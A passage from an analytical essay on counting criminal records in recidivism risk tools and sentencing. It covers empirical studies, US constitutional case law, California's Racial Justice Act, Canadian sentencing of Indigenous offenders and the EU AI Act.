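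*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) overstates this finding when it describes the score as predicting recidivism for every man under 21, whatever his criminal history. Under the Pennsylvania Code, a score below 5 is low risk, 5 to just under 12 is typical and 12 or more is high risk. A young man who can't score below 5 may still be classed as typical, as about 78 per cent of offenders are, and that class is not a prediction that he will reoffend. The practical effect is also modest. The sentencing form recommends that the judge get additional information for low-risk and high-risk offenders, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, but the commission makes no recommendation for typical offenders. A young man with no convictions loses the chance of the recommendation that low-risk offenders get, which might have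 led to a more lenient sentence.

Cheon and colleagues also ran their own test, using data on 29,400 people from New York State. They trained models to predict a new arrest within three years, then simulated erasing some or all of people's prior arrests and having them complete more programmes. For 5,084 people, the prediction of a new arrest almost never changed. Cheon and colleagues report this as 17.3 per cent of the people predicted to reoffend, but 5,084 is 17.3 per cent of the whole sample, so the share among those predicted to reoffend may be higher. Age at release and a label for drug abuse contributed most to these predictions staying the same.

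Dropping the record would not help these people, because their scores depend on facts that the record doesn't contain. Starr objects that risk tools judge people by group averages and not by conduct, and that objection would apply more strongly to a tool that left out the record.

### When a conviction gets old

A less drastic change is to stop counting old convictions, on the grounds that they become less predictive over time. In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway followed people born in Philadelphia in 1958. Soon after an arrest, those with a record were much more likely to offend than those without one. After six or seven years with no new arrest, their risk was close to that of people who had never had a record, though still slightly higher.

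In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009) used the records of people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to estimate how long it takes for their risk of a new arrest to fall to that of other people their age. For those arrested at eighteen, it took 7.7 years after an arrest for robbery and 3.8 years after an arrest for burglary.

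The fading can happen even if nobody changes. Most people who reoffend do so within a few years, which gives them a more recent conviction, so those whose latest conviction is ten years old are the ones who didn't reoffend. An old conviction followed by many new ones therefore indicates a higher risk than an old conviction followed by none.

Some tools already take account of how old an offence is. In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), four of the seventeen predictors accounted for about half the predictive power in a set of probation data: time since the last violent arrest, age, age at first arrest and number of jail sentences. The men's PATTERN form adds seven points to the general score for serious violence in the past five years, but two if it happened more than fifteen years ago. The New York tool gives one point for any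 prior conviction, however old, and up to eleven more for misdemeanour convictions from the past three years. The federal sentencing guidelines are cruder, since they count a long prison sentence in full for a set period, usually fifteen years, and then not at all.

A time limit reduces accuracy only slightly if the convictions it removes no longer predict much. It narrows the gap between groups only if the group with more long records also has more that would be short without old convictions. Suppose 150 of group A's 600 long records, and 50 of group B's 300, would be short without convictions more than ten years old. Ignoring those convictions reduces the gap in average sentences from 3.6 months to 12 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 2.4 months. If the number were 100 in each group, 200 people would serve less time, but the gap would still be 3.6 months.

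### Hiding the record from the person who decides

People who aren't shown a criminal record can guess what is in it, which a formula that leaves the record out can't do. The best evidence of this comes from hiring, where many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on job applications. Supporters hoped these laws would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have records.

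Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Employers who asked about records called back applicants without a conviction 63 per cent more often. But among employers who had to remove the question, white applicants got 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 per cent more after it.

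Groups A and B show how this can happen. An employer who wants to avoid people with long records, and can see the records, has 400 acceptable applicants in A and 700 in B. If the law hides the records, the employer knows only that 60 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B have long ones, and the easiest way to avoid those people is to prefer B. The 400 people in A with short records lose most, because they can no longer prove that their records are short.

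Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020) measured employment rather than callbacks in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*. They compared places that adopted the laws at different times and found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. This result is less certain than the experiment's, because when Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the dates of some laws, the effect remained in one national survey but not in a larger one.

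How far these findings apply to courts depends on how much freedom the judge has. If a sentencing guideline ignored prior convictions, everyone convicted of the same offence would get the same range, and a judge who stayed within it would have limited room to act on a guess about a defendant's record. A bail judge has more freedom and can see the defendant's race, age and clothes. If the law hid the record from that judge, a Black defendant who had never been arrested would have no way to distinguish himself from one arrested ten times. Hiding records at bail would be safer with a fixed rule about whom to detain, but the New York rule based on the charge alone predicted who would be arrested again no better than a lottery.

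## What the law counts as a fair basis for decisions

American law lets sentencing judges see a defendant's criminal record. When Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984, it listed eleven facts about offenders for the commission to consider in writing guidelines, including criminal history. The same subsection, 28 U.S.C. § 994(d), requires the guidelines to be "entirely neutral" on race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. Justia's *Appendix B* reprints both passages.

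### What neutrality means in the federal guidelines

The Commission has to use the listed facts only to the extent it finds them relevant, but Congress was firmer about some of them. In the next subsection, it described schooling, employment and family ties as generally poor reasons for sending someone to prison. Other parts of the section require substantial prison terms for people with two or more earlier felony convictions, and terms near the legal maximum for certain repeat violent and drug offenders.

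Congress therefore can't have meant that the guidelines must affect every group equally, because it would then have both required and forbidden the recidivist premium in the same section. The more natural reading is that the guidelines may not use race, sex or poverty as reasons for a sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission took this view in its *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2011), where it told judges that these traits "are not relevant in the determination of a sentence". This reading is close to Starr and Holder's distinction between what people did and who they are, and it fits the traditional view that the record should count.

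Judges still count criminal records under the federal sentencing guidelines, but recent amendments have changed how they do it. According to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025), the changes of November 2025 included new rules for calculating criminal history. If a court sentences someone on the same day for two offences, the guidelines normally treat the two sentences as one, unless police arrested the person for the first offence before the second took place. At least one federal appeals court had counted a traffic stop as an arrest for this purpose, which could give a driver extra points. Under the new rule, only a formal arrest counts. The guidelines kept the six criminal history categories in both this revision and the next one, in November 2026.

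### Why an unequal effect is not enough

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution is the obvious basis for challenging longer sentences for people with prior convictions. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a rule that openly uses race, so the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They apply a test that is somewhat easier for the government to meet when a rule uses gender, and they usually accept rules that disadvantage the poor if there is any rational basis for them. A rule that counts convictions mentions none of these traits, so a challenger has to prove that lawmakers or officials intended to discriminate.

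*Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the 1979 case about Massachusetts's preference for veterans, shows how hard it is to prove intentional discrimination when earlier discrimination shaped the criterion. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on an exam for a state job in 1971, but the preference placed her behind five male veterans. Few women could have earned the preference, because for nearly twenty years federal law had limited women to about 2 per cent of the enlisted forces. The Supreme Court accepted that the military might have discriminated, but said this history was "not on trial". Feeney had to show that Massachusetts chose the preference at least partly "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

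A defendant who objects to the use of his criminal record is in much the same position. He may have good evidence that police once targeted people of his race, but the legislature can say that it adopted longer sentences for people with prior convictions to punish repeat offending, and that it knew, at most, that those sentences would affect some groups more than others.

*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) applied the same requirement, proof of discriminatory purpose, to criminal sentences. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. After accounting for 39 non-racial factors, the study found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed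 the study was sound but ruled 5–4 against McCleskey because he hadn't proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

The majority in *McCleskey* worried that if statistics were enough, defendants could use them to challenge any kind of sentence, and on the basis of many traits besides race. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that this sounded like "a fear of too much justice". The worry is somewhat reasonable for criminal records, since almost every guideline sentence depends on one. But it is only a reason to doubt that courts could handle the complaints, which could still be right. The majority also said that legislatures were better placed to weigh such evidence. So *Feeney* and *McCleskey* mostly leave lawmakers to decide whether it is fair to use a record shaped by discrimination, and don't establish that it is. Someone who accepts Hellman's principle of compounding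 injustice could therefore agree with both rulings as limits on judges.

### Literacy tests after segregated schools

Ten years before *Feeney*, the Court took earlier discrimination into account in *Gaston County v. United States* (1969). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had suspended literacy tests for voters in places with low turnout or registration. Gaston County, in North Carolina, wanted to reinstate its test and argued that it now treated everyone the same. But the county had sent Black children to separate and inferior schools for decades. The Court left the suspension in place because it found that even an impartial test would "perpetuate these inequities in a different form".

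This is the closest the Supreme Court has come to Hellman's principle. The test measured literacy accurately, but the objection was that the county would be taking the vote away from people because of an effect of its own injustice. A court would be doing something similar if it lengthened a sentence because of a conviction produced by the same state's biased policing. The county had to drop the test for everyone, including white people who had never been to a segregated Black school, so there was no need to ask why each person couldn't read. Reducing the sentence increase for prior convictions for everyone would similarly avoid the need to ask why each defendant has a record.

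Two differences limit the comparison. The Court was interpreting a statute, and ten years earlier it had held that the Constitution allows a fairly administered literacy test. Illiteracy also harms nobody else, whereas most convictions record a wrong that the defendant chose to do. *Gaston County* shows that a legislature can make earlier discrimination a reason to give up a neutral rule, but not that courts must do so when the legislature hasn't asked them to.

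### Challenging an old conviction

A defendant can also challenge one of the convictions behind the premium rather than the premium itself. *United States v. Tucker* (1972) seemed to support such challenges. In 1953, a federal judge sentenced Forrest Tucker to 25 years for bank robbery after considering three earlier felony convictions. It later emerged that in two of those cases Tucker had no lawyer and hadn't validly waived his right to one. The Supreme Court sent the case back for resentencing because the judge had treated Tucker as a man with three felonies, unaware that two states had unconstitutionally imprisoned him for over ten years.

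*Custis v. United States* (1994) limited the exception to convictions obtained through a complete denial of counsel. Darren Custis received 235 months for possessing a gun, under a law that raises the penalty for people with three serious convictions. He argued that his lawyer in an earlier Maryland case had been incompetent and that he hadn't understood what he was agreeing to in another. The Court held that a federal defendant has no constitutional right to raise such defects at sentencing. A judge can usually confirm a complete denial of counsel from the old file, but reviewing other defects would require reconstructing old cases whose transcripts may be missing, and would weaken the finality of convictions. Custis could still challenge the convictions in the courts that imposed them or through habeas corpus (a petition against unlawful custody) and, if he succeeded, ask for a new federal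 sentence, but time limits often block these challenges.

Under these rulings, a court shouldn't add time for a conviction that the state obtained by denying someone a lawyer, which supports part of the case for correcting the record. But the rulings don't help someone who was correctly convicted through proper procedures and complains that police would have ignored the same conduct in another district. They also don't help someone who pleaded guilty because he couldn't afford bail.

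Judges have sometimes used their discretion instead. In *United States v. Leviner* (1998), Nancy Gertner, a federal judge in Boston, sentenced a Black man for illegally possessing a gun. Traffic offences had contributed heavily to his criminal history score, and Gertner noted evidence that police stopped Black drivers more often than others. She concluded that the score overstated how serious his past was, and gave him 30 months, well below the recommended range. Gertner discounted his record because of biased policing, but her decision didn't oblige other judges to do the same.

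Gertner relied on a guideline that let judges sentence below the range when a defendant's record looked worse than it was. In 2023 the Commission added convictions for possessing a small amount of marijuana as an example. It deleted the provision in November 2025, along with nearly all other formal departures from the range. The Commission didn't intend this to change outcomes, since judges can use their general sentencing powers to reach the same result. But defence lawyers can no longer cite a guideline that specifically allows a lower sentence for this reason.

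### Gender and race in risk tools

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS, a risk instrument that openly uses a group trait, gender. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high-risk COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by supervision. Loomis argued that the tool's use of gender denied him due process. The court answered that taking account of gender made the scores more accurate, which served defendants as well as the state, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender.

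The result might differ under the Equal Protection Clause, which Loomis didn't invoke. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state cited figures showing that police arrested 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 per cent of women the same age. Although the men's rate was eleven times as high, the Court thought it unfair to restrict all young men because of the 2 per cent. A man whose risk score is higher because he is male could make the same complaint. A state could reply that the tool uses gender as one fact among many, and that ignoring it would overstate women's risk. Courts haven't settled which argument is stronger.

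*Loomis* bars judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, but lets them use it to choose conditions of supervision or identify people who could safely stay out of prison. Judges must also receive written warnings, including one that some studies had found COMPAS disproportionately rated minority defendants as high risk. This comes close to the view that courts should keep the score and change its consequences. However, the limits apply only to the score, so a judge can still impose a longer sentence because of the convictions that helped produce it.

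Using race is much riskier legally. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court reopened a Texas death sentence because the defense lawyer had called a psychologist who said that being Black made the defendant more likely to be violent. A tool that added points for being Black would almost certainly be unlawful. The dispute is over tools that use race to help Black defendants or to make scores more accurate.

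Purves and Davis describe separate tracks in which a drug conviction adds fewer points for a Black defendant. A white defendant could easily challenge this by arguing that the state treated him worse because of his race, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious university admissions, the Supreme Court recognised only two interests that had justified using race: preventing immediate danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A city might rely on the second if a court had already found that its police made illegal stops because of race, and if the adjustment covered only convictions from those stops. An adjustment based on a general estimate of bias across a state would be much harder to defend.

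Yang and Dobbie's race-neutralised model has a better chance in court, because no defendant's own race changes the result. Yang and Dobbie argue that courts should accept it because it removes an influence of race that would otherwise enter through the record. An opponent could answer that the designers still used racial data to choose the weights, knowing that those weights would change the racial balance of who goes free. No US court appears to have ruled on such a tool.

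A rule that ignored everyone's convictions for drug possession would be legally safer than either. It could still face a challenge if lawmakers adopted it to help one race, because the test under *Feeney* is lawmakers' purpose. But the rule would shorten white defendants' sentences too, so a challenger would struggle to show that lawmakers wanted to burden a race.

### California's Racial Justice Act

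California's Racial Justice Act, which took effect in 2021, goes further than these constitutional rules. It rejects *McCleskey* and lets defendants prove a violation without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. Chien, Ball and Sundstrom call the Act's test for racial disparity the first of its kind. The Act covers race, ethnicity and national origin, so it doesn't help defendants whose records reflect only poverty or gender.

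A defendant who relies on statistics has to prove both that prosecutors or judges in the county have treated people of the defendant's race more harshly than others, and that the defendant personally received a more serious charge or a longer sentence than "similarly situated" people. In a claim about charges, those people must also have engaged in similar conduct.

If a Black man gets five years for a robbery and a white man gets three, the prosecutor can say that the first had three prior convictions and the second had one. California's original Racial Justice Act didn't specify whether that answer was enough. FDAP's *Impact of AB 256 Racial Justice Act for All on the RJA* (2022) describes a 2022 amendment that addressed this. Under the current text, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1071* (2025), which revised the Act's procedures, conviction history "may be a relevant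 factor" in deciding who is similarly situated. But if the defence produces evidence that racial profiling or a history of racially biased policing may have affected that history, the court "shall consider the evidence".

In the robbery example, suppose two of the Black man's three convictions are for drug possession, and his lawyer shows that local police searched Black drivers far more often than white ones and found drugs no more often. The judge could decide that he resembles white robbers with one conviction and compare his sentence with theirs. But the clause only requires the judge to consider the evidence and doesn't specify how much weight to give it, so the judge could also reasonably decide that the man did possess the drugs and that the convictions should count in full.

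Another part of the Act, which may be stronger, applies once the defendant has shown a disparity. The prosecution can then defend the disparity with race-neutral reasons, but only if implicit, systemic or institutional racial bias did not influence them. Read strictly, this would stop a prosecutor from relying on any record that biased policing helped to create. A prosecutor would answer that the Legislature wouldn't have told judges to consider evidence of bias if any such bias automatically excluded the record, and neither reading is obviously right.

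A defendant has to show more as the case goes on, according to the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025) and the 2025 bill.

| What the defendant wants | What the defendant must show |
|---|---|
| A free lawyer after conviction | A plausible claim |
| Data held by the state | A plausible factual basis, from specific facts, for thinking a violation might have occurred |
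| A hearing | Facts that, if true, make a violation more than merely possible, but not necessarily more likely than not |
| A remedy | That a violation more likely than not occurred |

If only the sentence broke the rule, the judge must cancel that sentence and impose a new one that is no longer than the first. The judge may also reduce a charge that prosecutors brought more readily against people of one race.

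The clause about conviction history is a legislative correction for how police and courts produced the record. It is narrower than Hellman's principle because it mentions profiling and biased policing but not bad schools or discrimination by employers. A man who stole because employers turned him down for being Black couldn't use it, although Hellman would see a reason for leniency.

### How the Act has fared in court

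The leading decision on what a defendant must show to get a hearing is the California Court of Appeal's *Michael Earl Mosby III v. The Superior Court of Riverside County* (2024). Prosecutors sought the death penalty against Mosby, a Black man charged with a drive-by murder in April 2014. A Los Angeles court had already convicted him of two more murders from the same month. One of his experts studied about 800 Riverside murder cases from 2007 to 2019. After accounting for criminal history, the number of victims and other facts, the expert reported that prosecutors were 9.06 times more likely to file notice that they would seek death against Black defendants than against white defendants.

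The trial judge accepted that a county-wide disparity existed but refused a hearing because he wanted evidence about a white defendant with a similar crime and record. Mosby's lawyers then described several white defendants who had escaped the death penalty, including a man with an earlier murder conviction who shot a fellow member of a white supremacist group. Prosecutors pointed out differences between each case and Mosby's, and the judge again refused a hearing. The appeal court ordered one, holding that the examples were similar enough and that prosecutors should explain the differences at the hearing.

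The court quoted the clause on biased policing but did not need to apply it. Mosby's record helped him because it made him comparable to white men with murder convictions, and two murder convictions are unlikely to result from heavy patrols. The expert's analysis did not adjust records for biased policing. If such policing had lengthened Black defendants' records, controlling for those records would have hidden part of the disparity, a problem called included-variable bias.

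Mosby had both statistics and examples, so the court left open whether statistics alone would be enough for a hearing. In *P. v. Robinson* (2025), an unpublished California Court of Appeal decision, a man charged with human trafficking offered only statistics and lost because he hadn't compared his case with any involving a defendant of another race. The *Robinson* court also quoted the clause without applying it. Later that year, the Legislature declared in the bill that it intended statistics alone to be enough for a hearing, and that they could sometimes prove a violation.

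In July 2025 the staff of the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code, a state body, knew of only three statistical claims under the Act that trial courts had decided after a hearing. Two failed, and in the third, from Contra Costa County, the judge dismissed an allegation that would have increased the punishment for gang murders, after an expert testified that prosecutors were almost 44 per cent more likely to add it when the defendant was Black. The staff also reported that no court had interpreted the Act's instruction to consider historically biased policing, which they thought would help judges deal with differences in criminal history.

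The next test may come from California's Three Strikes law, which doubles many sentences for people with one earlier serious or violent felony and can require 25 years to life for people with two. *Supreme Court sets up possible trials on systemic racism* (Ettinger, 2025) lists California Supreme Court orders about racial disparities in these sentences in Orange, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego counties, among others. The court made a similar order for Alameda County that November (California Supreme Court, 2025). So far these orders concern whether prisoners should get lawyers. *In re Lynex* (2026) concerned the same question, and an appeal court sided with a man who said that prosecutors disproportionately charged Black defendants with murder and gun enhancements.

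Prosecutors in Three Strikes cases will probably say that Black defendants get longer sentences because they have more strikes. Defendants could then use the clause to question those strikes, but strikes are mostly for violent and other serious crimes. The evidence that policing inflates Black people's records is much stronger for drug offences than for violent ones, so the clause may help least in the cases where a record adds most to the sentence.

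The state's highest court first interpreted the Act in June 2026, in four cases. According to California Courts Newsroom's *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026), the court overturned a death sentence because a prosecutor had compared a Black defendant to a "Bengal tiger", but two justices thought the rulings otherwise narrowed the Act by leaving some violations without a remedy. In late October, Riverside County held what the ACLU (2026) describes as the state's first evidentiary hearing under the Act in a capital case. The ACLU's experts estimated that the odds of a death notice were 7.31 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ACLU published its account before any ruling. Urell's *AG Concludes Racial Bias in the Death Penalty Violates California Constitution* (2026) reports that in December, in a separate case, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta,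 concluded that racial bias makes California's death penalty unconstitutional.

None of these decisions discounted a defendant's record because of biased policing, and no published California ruling appears to have done so by early December 2026. A trial judge might have done so without publishing a ruling. One obstacle is that a defendant needs data on how police treated people of different races who behaved the same way, in the relevant county and often many years ago. Such data sometimes exist. Criminal Legal News' *California Court of Appeal Issues Writ of Mandate* describes a case in which Elijah Jackson, a Black defendant, used police data to win a hearing on whether San Diego officers were biased. Jackson was challenging police conduct in his current case, but a lawyer could use similar figures to question an old conviction.

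### Canada

Canadian judges must consider the disadvantages Indigenous people face when sentencing them, even without data of this kind. The Criminal Code requires judges to consider every reasonable alternative to prison, with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders. In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges must take notice of the history of colonialism and residential schools, and of how it continues to lead to lower incomes, less education and more imprisonment for Indigenous people. Offenders don't have to prove that this history caused their crime.

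Manasie Ipeelee, an Inuk man with a long and violent record, had broken a condition of his supervision by drinking. The court cut his sentence from three years to one. It warned that apparently neutral criteria such as employment and education can hide a strong bias, and told judges to make sure they weren't contributing to continuing discrimination. This instruction is close to Hellman's principle. The court also relied on the view that deprivation reduces blame, whether or not the deprivation was unjust.

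Canada still allows the premium, so an Indigenous offender's convictions can count against them. The approach also doesn't fully extend to other groups. In *R. v. Morris* (2021), Ontario's highest court held that judges can consider how anti-Black racism affected a Black offender, but only if the racism has some connection to the offender's own circumstances.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools the prison service used to score risk, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court agreed that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known of the concern for years and hadn't investigated. But Ewert hadn't proved that the tools were inaccurate, and the court found no violation of his constitutional rights. The ruling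 supports correcting inaccurate risk scores. It wouldn't help an Indigenous prisoner whose score was accurate but reflected past injustice, though *Ipeelee* could help the same person at sentencing.

### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Its preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of traits that can't be the sole basis for such a prediction. The ban doesn't cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

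A conviction is a verifiable fact linked to a crime, but to a past crime rather than the one the tool predicts. Elsewhere, the EU's AI Act suggests that lawmakers expected law enforcement authorities to keep using criminal records. It classes tools that assess reoffending risk or past criminal behaviour as "high-risk", which allows their use subject to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

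This is the same distinction that Starr and Holder make, and it has the same weakness. A tool that relied on place of birth alone would be illegal, but also counting convictions could make it lawful, even if police had concentrated on people born in certain places. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. This could expose some of the bias from uneven policing, but only if developers had a measure of conduct that didn't come from the police.

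The AI Act also wouldn't apply to a judge who reads the file and adds a year for three old thefts, or to a clerk who adds up points by hand. Since 2008, EU law has in fact required courts to give convictions from other member states the same effect as domestic ones. A theft conviction from a heavily policed district in one country can therefore lengthen a sentence in another, where the judge knows even less about how the police made the arrest than a local judge would.
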